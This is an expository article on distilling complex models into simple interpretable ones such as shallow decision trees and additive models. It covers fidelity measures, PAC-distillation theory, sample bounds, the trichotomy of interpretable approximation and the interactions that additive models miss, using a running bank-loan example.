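# Approximating complex models with simple interpretable ones: what can be guaranteed, at what sample cost, and what is lost

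## What does it mean for a simple model to approximate a complex one?

Model distillation replaces a complicated machine-learning model with a simpler one that gives nearly the same outputs. People use it to save computation, since a small model runs faster, and to get a model they can read. For example, a person can follow a small decision tree line by line instead of facing a neural network's thousands of numerical weights. When readability is the goal, researchers also use the terms surrogate models, rule extraction and model simplification.

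Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. The network takes thirty facts about an applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". A loan officer can't explain a refusal from the network's weights, so the bank approximates the network with a decision tree of depth four, a flow chart that reaches a decision after at most four yes-or-no questions (is income above 30,000? any missed payment in the last two years?). Such a tree has at most 15 questions and 16 end points, called leaves, and fits on a page. Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) did something similar with three real credit-risk data sets in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*. They extracted rules from neural networks and laid them out as decision tables, so that a credit manager could explain why an applicant counted as good or bad.

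The network here is the teacher (papers also say source model or black box), and the tree is the student (surrogate, target model). The student class is the set of models from which the student must come, in this case all trees of depth at most four over the thirty facts. The input distribution, written $D$, describes how often each kind of application arrives at the bank. With the teacher written $f$ and the student $g$, the fidelity error is the probability that the two disagree on an input drawn from $D$:

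$$\mathrm{error}_{f,D}(g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,g(x) \neq f(x)\,]$$

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, builds his formal theory on this quantity. Fidelity is one minus the error.

A tree's fidelity depends on $D$. A tree might disagree with the network on 3% of salaried applicants and 15% of the self-employed. If the share of self-employed applicants then rises, the fidelity error rises too, even though neither model has changed. An average can also hide a group of applicants on whom the models often disagree. *ReasonX* (2026) defines fidelity leaf by leaf, as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same prediction as the leaf. The overall error is the sum, over leaves, of each leaf's share of applicants times its disagreement rate. A leaf that receives 10% of applicants and matches the network on only 60% of them contributes four percentage points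 of error, which is most of the total for a tree with 95% fidelity. Someone who cares about one refused applicant may prefer a local surrogate, a simple model fitted to the teacher only near one input.

A stricter standard requires $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input in the domain. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this exact equivalence with fidelity measured on data. It cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who gave an algorithm that compiles any random forest or boosted ensemble of trees into one tree of minimal size that computes the identical function. Even that tree may be too large to fit on the one page the bank wanted. Exact equivalence also concerns only outputs, so it does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the student to compute those outputs in the same way as the teacher.

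### Agreement with the teacher is not agreement with the truth

Accuracy is how often a model's predictions match the true labels, which here are whether each applicant would have repaid. For example, the network might be right on 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a tree might agree with the network on 950 of the same 1,000.

| | Tree agrees with network | Tree disagrees with network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
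| Network right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Network wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The tree has 95% fidelity and 87% accuracy. It is right in 870 cases, 860 where it agrees with the network and 10 where it doesn't, and it copies 90 of the network's 100 mistakes. If the bank wants to learn whom its network wrongly refuses, copying these mistakes is useful, because a tree that corrected them would describe the network less well. But if the bank plans to use the tree to decide who gets a loan, every copied mistake costs the bank money.

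With yes-or-no answers, the student's accuracy can differ from the teacher's by at most the fidelity error, so a tree with 95% fidelity to a 90% accurate network scores between 85% and 95%. A simple model trained without a teacher can also score in that range. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives an example, using medical insurance costs, in which a linear model did worse when trained to imitate a neural network than when trained on the true costs. The models were scored by $R^2$, the share of variance that a model accounts for. The network scored 0.87 on the true costs and an ordinary linear regression scored 0.78. A linear student fitted to the network matched its outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but scored only 0.67 on the true costs.

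One data set is enough for a counterexample but is little evidence of how often this happens, and an older experiment had the opposite result. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a paper from the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik compared trees extracted from networks with trees grown directly from the data. On a heart-disease data set, the extracted trees reached 81.8% accuracy, against 71.0% for C4.5, a standard tree-growing algorithm, and 84.5% for the networks themselves. On a DNA data set, the extracted trees matched the true labels (87.6%) slightly more often than they matched the networks' predictions (85.7%), so neither figure can substitute for the other.

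### From rule extraction to distillation

Earlier methods of rule extraction often required a special network architecture or training procedure, but Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, treated the network as a black box and used only its outputs for chosen inputs. In 2006 Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil also trained one model to mimic another, but for a different purpose. Their "model compression" replaced a large ensemble, which took too much computation to run, with one small neural network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised the idea under the name distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained the small model (the student) on soft labels, which are the large model's (the teacher's) probabilities for all the answers, whereas earlier tree extraction had used only the teacher's final answer. A general theory of what distillation can achieve,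 and what resources it requires, came much later than the practice.

### PAC learning and PAC-distillation

The theory borrows its form from PAC learning, which goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. The letters stand for "probably approximately correct". An unknown function $f$ from a known class labels the inputs. A learning algorithm receives $n$ inputs drawn independently from an unknown distribution $D$, together with their labels, and returns a function $g$. It succeeds if, for every $f$ in the class and every distribution $D$,

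$$\Pr[\,\mathrm{error}_{f,D}(g) \le \epsilon\,] \ge 1 - \delta$$

There are two tolerances because two things can go wrong. The sample may be very unrepresentative by chance, and $\delta$ bounds the probability of that. Even a reasonably representative sample misses rare inputs, and $\epsilon$ bounds the error they cause.

Boix-Adserà's PAC-distillation keeps this requirement unchanged but gives the algorithm the teacher $f$ itself, for instance as the full list of a network's weights, along with the random inputs. The algorithm still does not know $D$. A distiller can label the inputs with the teacher and then run a learning algorithm, so any solution to the learning problem also solves the distillation problem. Distillation is interesting when knowing the teacher saves samples or computing time.

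Both definitions demand a small absolute error, which may be impossible. If the best depth-4 tree disagrees with the bank's network on 7% of applicants, no algorithm will return one that disagrees on 2%. Agnostic distillation relaxes the goal so that the student only has to come within $\epsilon$ of the best student in the class:

$$\Pr[\,\mathrm{error}_{f,D}(g) - \min_{g' \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{error}_{f,D}(g') \le \epsilon\,] \ge 1 - \delta$$

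where $\mathcal{G}$ is the student class. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, a tree that disagrees on 9% of applicants now counts as a success.

| | PAC learning | PAC-distillation | Agnostic distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input distribution $D$ | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Random inputs from $D$ | known | known | known |
| The function $f$ to match | known only through its labels on those inputs | known in full | known in full |
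| Error allowed | at most $\epsilon$ | at most $\epsilon$ | at most $\epsilon$ above the best in the class |

If the algorithm also knew $D$, it could in principle compute every candidate's fidelity error exactly, leaving only the search among candidates. If the student class contained the teacher, the algorithm could just return $f$. Learning theorists often allow "improper" learners, which may return a function from outside the class under study, but this doesn't help someone who needs a readable tree. The definitions do not require the student to be readable, however. For example, *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) uses PAC-distillation with graph neural networks as students.

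How many samples a learner needs depends on how flexible its class of models is. For yes-or-no models, the standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a depth-4 tree that splits only on income has up to 16 leaves, which cut the income line into at most 16 intervals. For any 16 different incomes and any pattern of approvals and refusals, some such tree produces the pattern, but none can produce 17 incomes that alternate between approve and refuse. The VC dimension is therefore 16, and it grows as the tree gets more features to split on. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that a finite number of samples suffices for PAC learning, as Valiant defined it, whatever the distribution, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The rule is different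 for distillation, because the distiller has access to the teacher model.

### Three kinds of access to the teacher

"Knowing the teacher" can mean having different levels of access to it. An outside auditor with a log of past applications and decisions has only the teacher's answers on random inputs, like an ordinary PAC learner. A customer of the scoring service has query access, meaning they can submit an application they made up and see the result. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes the counterpart in learning theory, PAC learning with membership queries. The bank's own engineers can also inspect the network's weights and its activations, the intermediate values inside the network. Each level includes all the access of the levels before it.

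Query access helps because data runs out as a tree grows. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease set had 303 patients, so after three rounds of splitting, fewer than 40 remain, on average, at each node to inform the fourth split. TREPAN instead generated new inputs that satisfied the earlier splits on the path and used the network to label them, so that every split was based on at least 1,000 cases. The weakness of this method is that it drew each feature separately from its own distribution in the training data, subject only to the constraints on the path, which can produce a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The network will label such a case, and the tree may then use one of its few splits on cases that never occur in practice.

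In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates for 32 clinical prediction models using only queries to them. The mean gap between surrogate and original was 0.126 in the log-odds of the predicted outcome, which is about the difference between a 20% and a 22% risk. An analyst's surrogates had a mean gap of 0.186. The language model's surrogates were least faithful for neural networks, although the researchers had expected tree models to be the hardest to describe.

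The advantage of having a network's weights and activations, rather than only querying it, depends on what the network has learned. Boix-Adserà shows that queries are enough when the network computes a junta, a function of many variables that depends on only a few of them. His algorithm for decision trees uses the activations. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a linear function of the activations can recover meaningful intermediate features.

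### Where the error comes from

Suppose the bank's finished tree disagrees with the network on 10% of all applicants. The best possible depth-4 tree disagrees on 7% of them, and the tree that best fits the bank's sample disagrees on 8.5%. The bank's software missed the best-fitting tree because it picks one question at a time and never revisits earlier choices. The 10% consists of 7 points of approximation error, 1.5 points of estimation error from choosing on a finite sample, and 1.5 points of computation error from an imperfect search.

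In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet made this split for ordinary learning. They measured error against the best possible prediction of the true output and called the last part optimisation error. The same split works when error is measured against the teacher. A richer student class lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, and more examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process. They also point out that finding the exact best fit to a sample is of little use, because the sample only roughly represents $D$.

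Distillation makes some parts of the error easier to reduce. Each label takes just one run of the teacher, so a bank with plenty of old applications can easily reduce the estimation error. It can reduce the computation error by using solvers that find provably optimal trees. According to the survey on combinatorial optimisation, these solvers need only the teacher's outputs in place of true labels, though the search can take very long. More data or computing cannot reduce the approximation error, which many of the positive theorems assume away. For example, Boix-Adserà's result on trees covers networks that already compute a small decision tree, and a bank has no guarantee that its network does.

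Only a larger student class can reduce a large approximation error, but its models may be harder to call interpretable. In the theorems, "interpretable" means belonging to a class chosen beforehand. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) takes it to mean a shallow tree whose questions come from a simple base class, such as one of bounded VC dimension, and acknowledges a continuing debate about the notion. This definition is a reasonable modelling decision, but it does not establish what people understand.

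Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted the parts of each tree instead of asking readers which trees they found easier. The result depends on which parts are counted, because a single TREPAN question can combine several conditions, as in "do at least two of these three conditions hold?" On the DNA promoter data, TREPAN's trees were simpler than C4.5's by number of questions (an average of 9.2 against 11.2) but about twice as complicated by number of symbols (23.8 against 11.2).

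### Checking a finished student

One guarantee needs almost no assumptions, and it concerns a student that already exists. The bank takes $n$ fresh applications drawn independently from $D$, runs both models on them and records the share $\hat p$ on which they disagree. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, limits the chance that $\hat p$ lies far from the true fidelity error $p$:

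$$\Pr[\,|\hat p - p| \ge t\,] \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

To know $p$ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, set $t = 0.01$ and make the right-hand side 0.05. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.0002} \approx 18{,}445$$

or about 18,450 applications in round numbers. The size of the teacher appears nowhere in the calculation, because each application contributes a single fact, agreement or disagreement. A network with a trillion weights needs the same number as one with a thousand. Nor does the bank need to know who repaid. Accuracy takes years to measure, and for refused applicants the bank may never learn the answer, but it can check fidelity in an afternoon.

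The number of applications needed depends more on the tolerance than on the confidence level. Relaxing the tolerance to 0.02 reduces it to about 4,600, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% at the original tolerance increases it to about 26,500. The bound is also conservative, because it has to cover the worst case of a disagreement rate near one half. If the true rate is around 5%, the usual normal approximation suggests that about 1,800 applications would be enough at the original tolerance and 95% confidence.

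The same formula gives wide margins of error for fidelity measured in small experiments. If we treat Craven and Shavlik's 303 heart patients as a single independent test sample, the reported fidelity of 94.1% has a margin of nearly 8 points either way. For their 20,000 protein-coding examples, the margin is just under one point.

The bank must, however, choose its tree before it draws the test applications. If it fits a thousand trees and keeps the one that agrees best on those same 18,450 cases, the choice will depend partly on luck, and the measured fidelity will tend to overstate the tree's true fidelity. The number of samples needed to choose safely this way depends on the student class as well as the tolerance.

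## When does a small interpretable approximation exist at all?

More data cannot help a bank if every tree of the size it wants disagrees too often with its network. Bressan and colleagues study when a faithful shallow tree exists, not how to find one. They prove that, for any given complex model and set of simple questions to split on, either one fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of fidelity, or no bound on the depth based on fidelity alone holds for every population.

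### Trees built from simple tests

The theory starts with a base class $\mathcal{H}$ of yes-or-no tests, such as "is income above $a$?" for every threshold $a$. A tree over $\mathcal{H}$ uses only tests from this class, and its depth measures its complexity. The teacher is a yes-or-no function $c$.

Three definitions describe how well such trees can approximate $c$. They differ in what one must choose before knowing the distribution $D$ and the allowed fidelity error $\epsilon$.

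| The teacher is | if |
|---|---|
| approximable | for every $D$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, some finite tree has fidelity error at most $\epsilon$ |
| interpretable | there is a function $r$ such that, for every $D$, some tree of depth at most $r(\epsilon)$ has fidelity error at most $\epsilon$ once $\epsilon$ is small enough, where "small enough" may depend on $D$ |
| uniformly interpretable | there is a function $r$ such that, for every $D$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, some tree of depth at most $r(\epsilon)$ has fidelity error at most $\epsilon$ |

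If the bank's network is only approximable, some tree matches it on this year's applicants, but matching it on next year's applicants might take a tree of depth 4,000 instead of 4. If the network is interpretable, the formula $r$ is fixed before the population is chosen, but it may apply only when the bank's target error is tiny. Uniform interpretability removes this restriction on the error.

### A disk, with three sets of tests

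Bressan and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a teacher that answers "yes" inside a disk in the plane and "no" outside. Suppose the disk has radius 1 and is centred at the origin.

If the tests can use only the horizontal coordinate, the disk is not even approximable. When half the probability is on the point $(0,0)$, inside the disk, and half is on $(0,2)$, outside it, every test gives the same result on both points, so every tree is wrong half the time.

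Now suppose each test can use any straight line and check which side of it a point lies on. A polygon drawn around the disk wrongly includes only the slivers between its sides and the circle. As the polygon gains sides, these slivers and their probability under any fixed distribution shrink to nothing, so the disk is approximable.

However, it is not interpretable. Suppose 1,500 points lie around the edge, alternately on the circle and very slightly outside it, so that they form the corners of a convex polygon. A line can pass through at most two of the 1,500 gaps between neighbours. A tree of depth 4 has at most 15 lines, which separate at most 30 neighbouring pairs. In each of the other pairs, of which there are at least 1,470, both points reach the same leaf and get the same label, so one is wrong. Each wrong point belongs to only two pairs, so the tree makes at least 735 errors, or 49%.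 A deeper tree does better on this ring but fails on a ring with enough extra points.

The result changes if there is a margin, for example if no input lies between radius 1 and radius 1.1. A regular octagon around the disk has its corners at radius 1.082, inside the empty band, so eight tests, one per side, classify every possible input correctly whatever the distribution. A tree can also use three lines through the centre on each path to find the right eighth of the plane, then a fourth test to check that side. This lowers the depth from eight to four, which shortens the longest explanation of a single decision, but it raises the number of leaves from nine to sixteen, so a person must read more to understand the whole tree.

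### The trichotomy

For a base class of finite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove that every teacher falls into exactly one of three cases:

- The teacher is not approximable.
- The teacher is approximable but not interpretable, so no rate $r$ exists.
- There is a constant $\kappa$, depending only on the teacher and the base class, such that trees of depth at most $\kappa$ reach every fidelity under every distribution.

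The theorem rules out teachers whose required depth grows like $\log(1/\epsilon)$ or $1/\epsilon$. If depth $2^{1/\epsilon}$ is always enough, then some constant depth is also always enough. Ordinary learning theory has no such gap, because error there can fall at several different rates as the sample grows.

When the VC dimension is infinite, the first two cases stay the same, but the theorem gives depth that grows at most in proportion to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ instead of constant depth.

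### From slightly better than guessing to a fixed depth

The proof assumes only that for every distribution over inputs, some tree of depth $d$ disagrees with the teacher on at most a $1/2 - \gamma$ fraction of inputs, where $\gamma > 0$ is the tree's advantage over a coin toss. The tree may depend on the distribution.

In a game over a finite set of $N$ inputs, one player picks an input, the other picks a depth-$d$ tree, and the tree player loses if the tree is wrong on that input. By assumption, for any distribution over the inputs, some tree is wrong with probability at most $1/2 - \gamma$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the tree player can do equally well choosing first, by drawing a tree from a single distribution that gives an error probability of at most $1/2 - \gamma$ on each of the $N$ inputs.

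Now draw $m$ trees from this mixture and let them vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong on any given input with probability at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. If $N e^{-2m\gamma^2} < 1$, some choice of $m$ trees gives a majority that is right on all $N$ inputs. For a million inputs and $\gamma = 1/4$, the calculation gives

$$m > \frac{\ln N}{2\gamma^2} = \frac{13.8}{0.125} \approx 110.5$$

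so 111 trees are enough. A single tree can carry out the vote by running the first tree, continuing from each of its leaves with the second, and so on, and labelling each final leaf by the majority. If each voter has depth 3, the combined tree has depth 333.

This depth still grows with $N$. Uniform convergence, which means that one sample estimates many probabilities accurately at once, removes the dependence. Here the sample consists of trees, and each input defines a yes-or-no function on trees that indicates whether a tree gets that input wrong. The VC dimension of these functions, called the dual VC dimension $d^*$, is finite whenever the original class has finite VC dimension. A constant multiple of $d^*/\gamma^2$ trees is then enough for any number of inputs, and this determines $\kappa$.

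The result extends from finite sets to an arbitrary distribution $D$ because some tree of depth $\kappa$ matches the teacher on every point in a large sample from $D$. Trees of depth $\kappa$ have finite VC dimension, so if the sample is large enough, this tree's error over $D$ is below $\epsilon$.

Moran and Yehudayoff's *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015) uses the same combination of minimax and dual VC dimension to prove that a bounded number of examples can encode the labels of an arbitrarily large sample. The dual dimension replaces the $\ln N$ that comes from checking the inputs one at a time, as Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*.

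When the advantage is small, a majority vote uses many more trees than necessary. In *Boosting Simple Learners*, Alon, Gonen and colleagues (2020) instead collect weak rules until, for every pair of inputs with opposite labels, at least one rule gives different answers. Some function of the rules' answers then gives every label correctly. That function may be complicated, but a decision tree can compute it with no extra depth, since each pattern of answers leads to its own leaf. With a million inputs and an advantage of 0.01, the voting argument uses about 69,000 trees, while Alon and colleagues' bound is about 2,800.

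The starting assumption is demanding because it has to hold for every distribution, including one concentrated on pairs of nearly identical applicants whom the network treats differently. In *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) show that if weak rules of VC dimension $V$ keep an advantage of order $\gamma$ under every possible labelling of $n$ inputs, then $n$ is at most a constant times $V/\gamma^2$. For 10,000 inputs, the advantage they can keep under every labelling is therefore at most a constant times $\sqrt{V}/100$. Shallow trees may have almost no advantage if the network's decisions have many unrelated exceptions.

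### Why the middle case has no rate

The starting assumption fails at every depth if, for each depth $k$, there is a distribution $D_k$ on which every tree of depth at most $k$ is wrong more than a quarter of the time. For the disk, these distributions are rings with more and more points as $k$ grows. When the assumption fails in this way, for any proposed rate there can be a single distribution on which trees do not achieve it.

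Suppose someone proposes a rate $r$. Choose depths $k_1, k_2, \ldots$ with $k_j \ge r(2^{-j}/4)$ and mix the corresponding distributions:

$$D = \tfrac12 D_{k_1} + \tfrac14 D_{k_2} + \tfrac18 D_{k_3} + \cdots$$

A tree with error at most $2^{-j}/4$ under $D$ has error at most $1/4$ under $D_{k_j}$, because $D_{k_j}$ has weight $2^{-j}$ in the mixture. The tree must therefore be deeper than $k_j$, and so deeper than $r(2^{-j}/4)$. This holds for every $j$, so the rate $r$ fails at arbitrarily small errors.

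For example, the rate $r(\epsilon) = 1/\epsilon$ would allow depth 128 for an overall error of $1/128$. The fifth component has weight $1/32$, so this rate fails if every tree of depth 128 is wrong on that component's ring more than a quarter of the time. Such a ring exists, although it has more than $2^{128}$ points. The mixture is an ordinary distribution and the disk can still be approximated under it, but the required depth grows faster than $r(\epsilon)$.

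### How deep does the tree have to be?

A more explicit bound comes from boosting, the technique of combining many weak rules into a strong one. If every distribution has a depth-$d$ tree with advantage $\gamma$, a tree with fidelity error at most $\epsilon$ exists at depth at most about

$$\frac{d}{2\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2\epsilon}$$

Bressan and colleagues adapt the argument from Kearns and Mansour (1996), who showed in *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms* that the usual way of growing trees, one split at a time, is a form of boosting.

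The construction grows the tree in phases. If a leaf receives a share $w$ of the inputs and the teacher labels a fraction $q$ of those "approve", the leaf's score is $w\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The sum of the scores over all leaves starts at no more than $1/2$. It is always at least the tree's error, because a leaf with the best label is wrong on a fraction $\min(q, 1-q)$ of its inputs, and $\min(q, 1-q) \le \sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

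In each phase, we reweight the inputs at each leaf so that approvals and refusals count equally, then attach a depth-$d$ tree that has advantage $\gamma$ on the reweighted inputs. Without the reweighting, a tree that always says "approve" could have an advantage at a leaf with mostly approvals without separating them from refusals. The attached tree multiplies the leaf's score by at most $\sqrt{1-4\gamma^2}$, which is at most $e^{-2\gamma^2}$. After $t$ phases the error is therefore at most $\tfrac12 e^{-2\gamma^2 t}$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $t$ gives the bound, where the logarithm is natural.

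For $d = 3$, $\gamma = 1/4$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$,

$$\frac{3}{2 \times (1/4)^2}\,\ln 50 = 24 \times 3.912 \approx 93.9$$

The number of phases must be whole, so 31.3 rounds up to 32 and the depth becomes 96. If depth-3 trees can always agree with the network on 75% of inputs, then a depth-96 tree can agree on 99%. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes depth 207, while keeping it at 0.01 and halving the advantage to $1/8$ takes depth 378. A full tree of depth 96 would have about $8 \times 10^{28}$ leaves. Most would be empty for any real set of applicants, but the bound does not guarantee a tree small enough to fit on a page.

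The boosting argument does not use the VC dimension, so the logarithmic bound also covers base classes of infinite VC dimension. Bressan and colleagues leave open whether the logarithm is necessary for these classes or constant depth always suffices, and no later paper appears to have answered this. Kearns and Mansour give a related lower bound, showing that depth must grow like $(1/\gamma^2)\log(1/\epsilon)$ if the only test errs independently with probability $1/2 - \gamma$ each time a tree uses it. This does not settle the question, because that test is random, whereas tests in a base class always give the same answer on the same input.

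Some teachers do seem to need the logarithm, as in the following example, where the randomness is in the input. Each input is the full set of numbered ballots from a two-candidate election that the winner took with exactly three quarters of the votes. The number of ballots can be any multiple of four. The teacher names the winner. A test fixes one ballot number for each electorate size and reads that ballot. A random test is wrong on each election with probability $1/4$, so for every distribution over elections some test is wrong at most a quarter of the time, and the boosting bound applies with $d = 1$. Now suppose the electorate is very large, each candidate is equally likely to win, and the ballots are in random order. A tree of depth $t$ reads at most $t$ ballots. Whichever candidate won, these ballots all favour the first candidate with probability close to $4^{-t}$ or more, and the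 tree then gives the same answer in both cases. Its error is therefore at least roughly $\tfrac12 4^{-t}$, so its depth has to grow with $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

### The same boundary in terms of algebra

A finite tree computes a combination of finitely many tests from $\mathcal{H}$, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A tree can also compute any such combination by running all the tests in turn. The set of these combinations is the algebra generated by $\mathcal{H}$, which Bressan and colleagues use to characterise interpretability.

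Suppose the inputs are natural numbers and the base class contains one test for each number, such as "is $x$ equal to 7?". A teacher that outputs "yes" on 2, 3 and 5 and "no" on everything else is a combination of three tests, so depth 3 is enough for every distribution. A teacher that outputs "yes" on the even numbers needs infinitely many of these tests. It is still approximable, since any distribution on the natural numbers puts at least 99% of its probability on some finite set, and a tree can check the members of that set one by one. But there is no rate, meaning no bound on the depth needed for a given error that holds for every distribution. On a uniform distribution over the first 2,000 numbers, a tree with 20 tests sends at least 1,980 of them to the same leaf and is wrong on at least 980. Adding the test "is $x$ even?" to the base class reduces the required depth to one.

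In general, a teacher is approximable when, for each distribution, it agrees with some combination of countably many tests except on a set of probability zero. If the class of tests has finite VC dimension, the teacher is uniformly interpretable when it is a finite combination of tests or of limits of tests. The limits matter on infinite domains. Suppose $x$ is a real number, the tests check whether $x \ge a$ for each $a > 0$, and the teacher outputs "yes" exactly when $x > 0$. No finite tree computes this, because it cannot separate zero from positive numbers below its smallest threshold. Yet for any distribution and any $\epsilon > 0$, a single test with $a$ close enough to zero has error below $\epsilon$. Depth one is therefore always enough, but the threshold $a$ depends on the distribution and on $\epsilon$.

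### What a constant depth is worth in practice

On a finite domain, showing that a constant exists establishes very little. Suppose the bank stores each of its thirty facts about an applicant as a 32-bit number. A tree with threshold tests can find the exact value of each fact in 32 tests by repeated halving, so it can identify the whole application in 960 tests and give the network's answer. Every teacher on these inputs, even one that assigns each application a fixed random answer, is therefore uniformly interpretable with $\kappa \le 960$. The voting argument gives a weaker bound, a depth of about 16,000 for $2^{960}$ possible applications, depth-3 voters and $\gamma = 1/4$.

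The general bound on the dual VC dimension can be far larger still. The dual dimension can be exponential in the VC dimension $V$, and the standard bound is $2^{V+1}$. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) bounds the VC dimension of trees of depth $d$ over $p$ features by $10 \cdot 2^d(d + \log_2 p)$, which is about 632 for depth 3 and thirty features. Using this value for $V$ gives a bound on the dual dimension with 191 digits.

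This is too pessimistic for threshold tests. A set of $m$ depth-3 trees contains at most $7m$ thresholds, which divide the space of applicants into at most $(7m/30 + 1)^{30}$ boxes, and all applicants in a box get the same answers from every tree. A dual dimension of $m$ requires at least $2^m$ boxes, which is impossible for $m > 157$. The constant in the theorem therefore depends heavily on the geometry of the tests. Even with a dual dimension of 157, the proof would lead to a vote of thousands of trees. Cai and colleagues avoid the dual dimension in sample compression, but their method shortens the list of examples that encodes the vote without limiting the vote to a few rules.

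For some teachers, every accurate tree is large, so a better proof could not guarantee a small one. Kearns and Mansour consider a teacher that takes the majority of $n$ yes-or-no variables, with tests that each read one variable. Depth $n is enough to compute the majority exactly, but every tree with error below $1/4$ under the uniform distribution has size exponential in $n$. For 31 variables, a tree that computes the majority exactly has about 600 million leaves, although a person can describe the teacher in one sentence. A teacher can thus be uniformly interpretable in the formal sense and still have no readable tree, because trees are an inefficient way to represent counting.

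The theorem also gives the bank no procedure for finding its tree. The minimax theorem shows that a good mixture of trees exists, and the boosting construction assumes that a suitable shallow tree is available at every leaf. Even if the bank knew that $\kappa$ was 6, it would still have to search among trees of depth 6, which can take a lot of computation.

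## What do linear models, additive models and decision trees leave out?

A bank that wants a readable student must choose a student class, and each class fails to capture different parts of the teacher's behavior. For simple teachers, we can calculate the approximation error by hand. When the teacher returns a number, such as a risk score, the usual measure of fidelity is $R^2$, here the share of the variance in the teacher's output that the student explains.

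A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so it can't represent curves. Suppose the score depends only on age, rescaled to a number $x$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, and the teacher is $f = x + x^2$. The two terms are uncorrelated and have variances $1/3$ and $4/45$. The best linear student is $x + 1/3$, which explains 15/19 of the variance, or 79%. If the teacher is $x^2$ alone, so that the youngest and oldest applicants get the highest scores, the best line is flat and explains none of the variance.

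### Additive models miss interactions

An additive model is a sum of curves, one for each input. It can match $x + x^2$ exactly, and a person can read it from one graph per input. However, it cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition measures this loss. It writes a function of finite variance as a sum with one term for every set of inputs:

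$$f = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \cdots$$

If the inputs are independent, each term can be computed by averaging. The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the mean of $f$. The main effect $f_i$ is the average of $f$ over all inputs except $x_i$, minus the mean. The pairwise term $f_{ij}$ is the average of $f$ over all inputs except $x_i$ and $x_j$, minus both main effects and the mean, and so on for larger sets. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $f$.

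Hegland and Pestov, in *Additive models in high dimensions*, prove that dropping every term with more than $m$ inputs leaves the approximation with the lowest mean squared error among all sums of functions of at most $m$ inputs. When $m = 1$, the mean squared error of the best additive student equals the variance of the interactions.

For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equal to $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let

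$$f = x_1 + x_2 + c\,x_1x_2$$

The main effects have variance 1 each and the interaction has variance $c^2$, so the best additive student, $x_1 + x_2$, explains $2/(2+c^2)$ of the variance. That is two thirds at $c = 1$ and one third at $c = 2$.

A student with a low $R^2$ can still match all of the teacher's decisions. At $c = 1$ the teacher outputs 3 when both inputs are 1, and $-1$ otherwise. If the bank approves teacher scores above $-0.5$, it approves only applicants whose inputs are both 1. The additive student outputs 2 for them and 0 or $-2$ for everyone else, so with a cutoff of 1 it gets every decision right. At $c = 2$ the teacher outputs 4 or 0 when the inputs are equal and $-2$ when they differ, so the bank approves applicants whose inputs are equal. No additive score with a cutoff can match these decisions. Its values for the two kinds of approved applicant have the same sum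 as its values for the two kinds of refused applicant, so the first two cannot both be above the cutoff while the other two are below it. An additive student therefore has a fidelity error of at least 25%.

The size of an interaction also depends on the population. Suppose the teacher outputs 1 if two independent conditions both hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds with probability $p$. The interaction term is $(x_1 - p)(x_2 - p)$, which accounts for a fraction $(1-p)/(1+p)$ of the output's variance. The best additive student therefore explains 95% of the variance if each condition holds for 90% of applicants, but only 18% if each holds for 10%.

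Many practitioners add tables for selected pairs of inputs to an additive model. These tables can mislead because an effect can be moved between a table and a main effect without changing the predictions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "and" and "or", which look like different interactions. When the yes-or-no inputs are evenly distributed, both are main effects plus a multiple of "exactly one of the two". The paper's algorithm repeatedly moves the weighted average of each row and column of a table into the main effects until it reaches the ANOVA terms for the chosen distribution.

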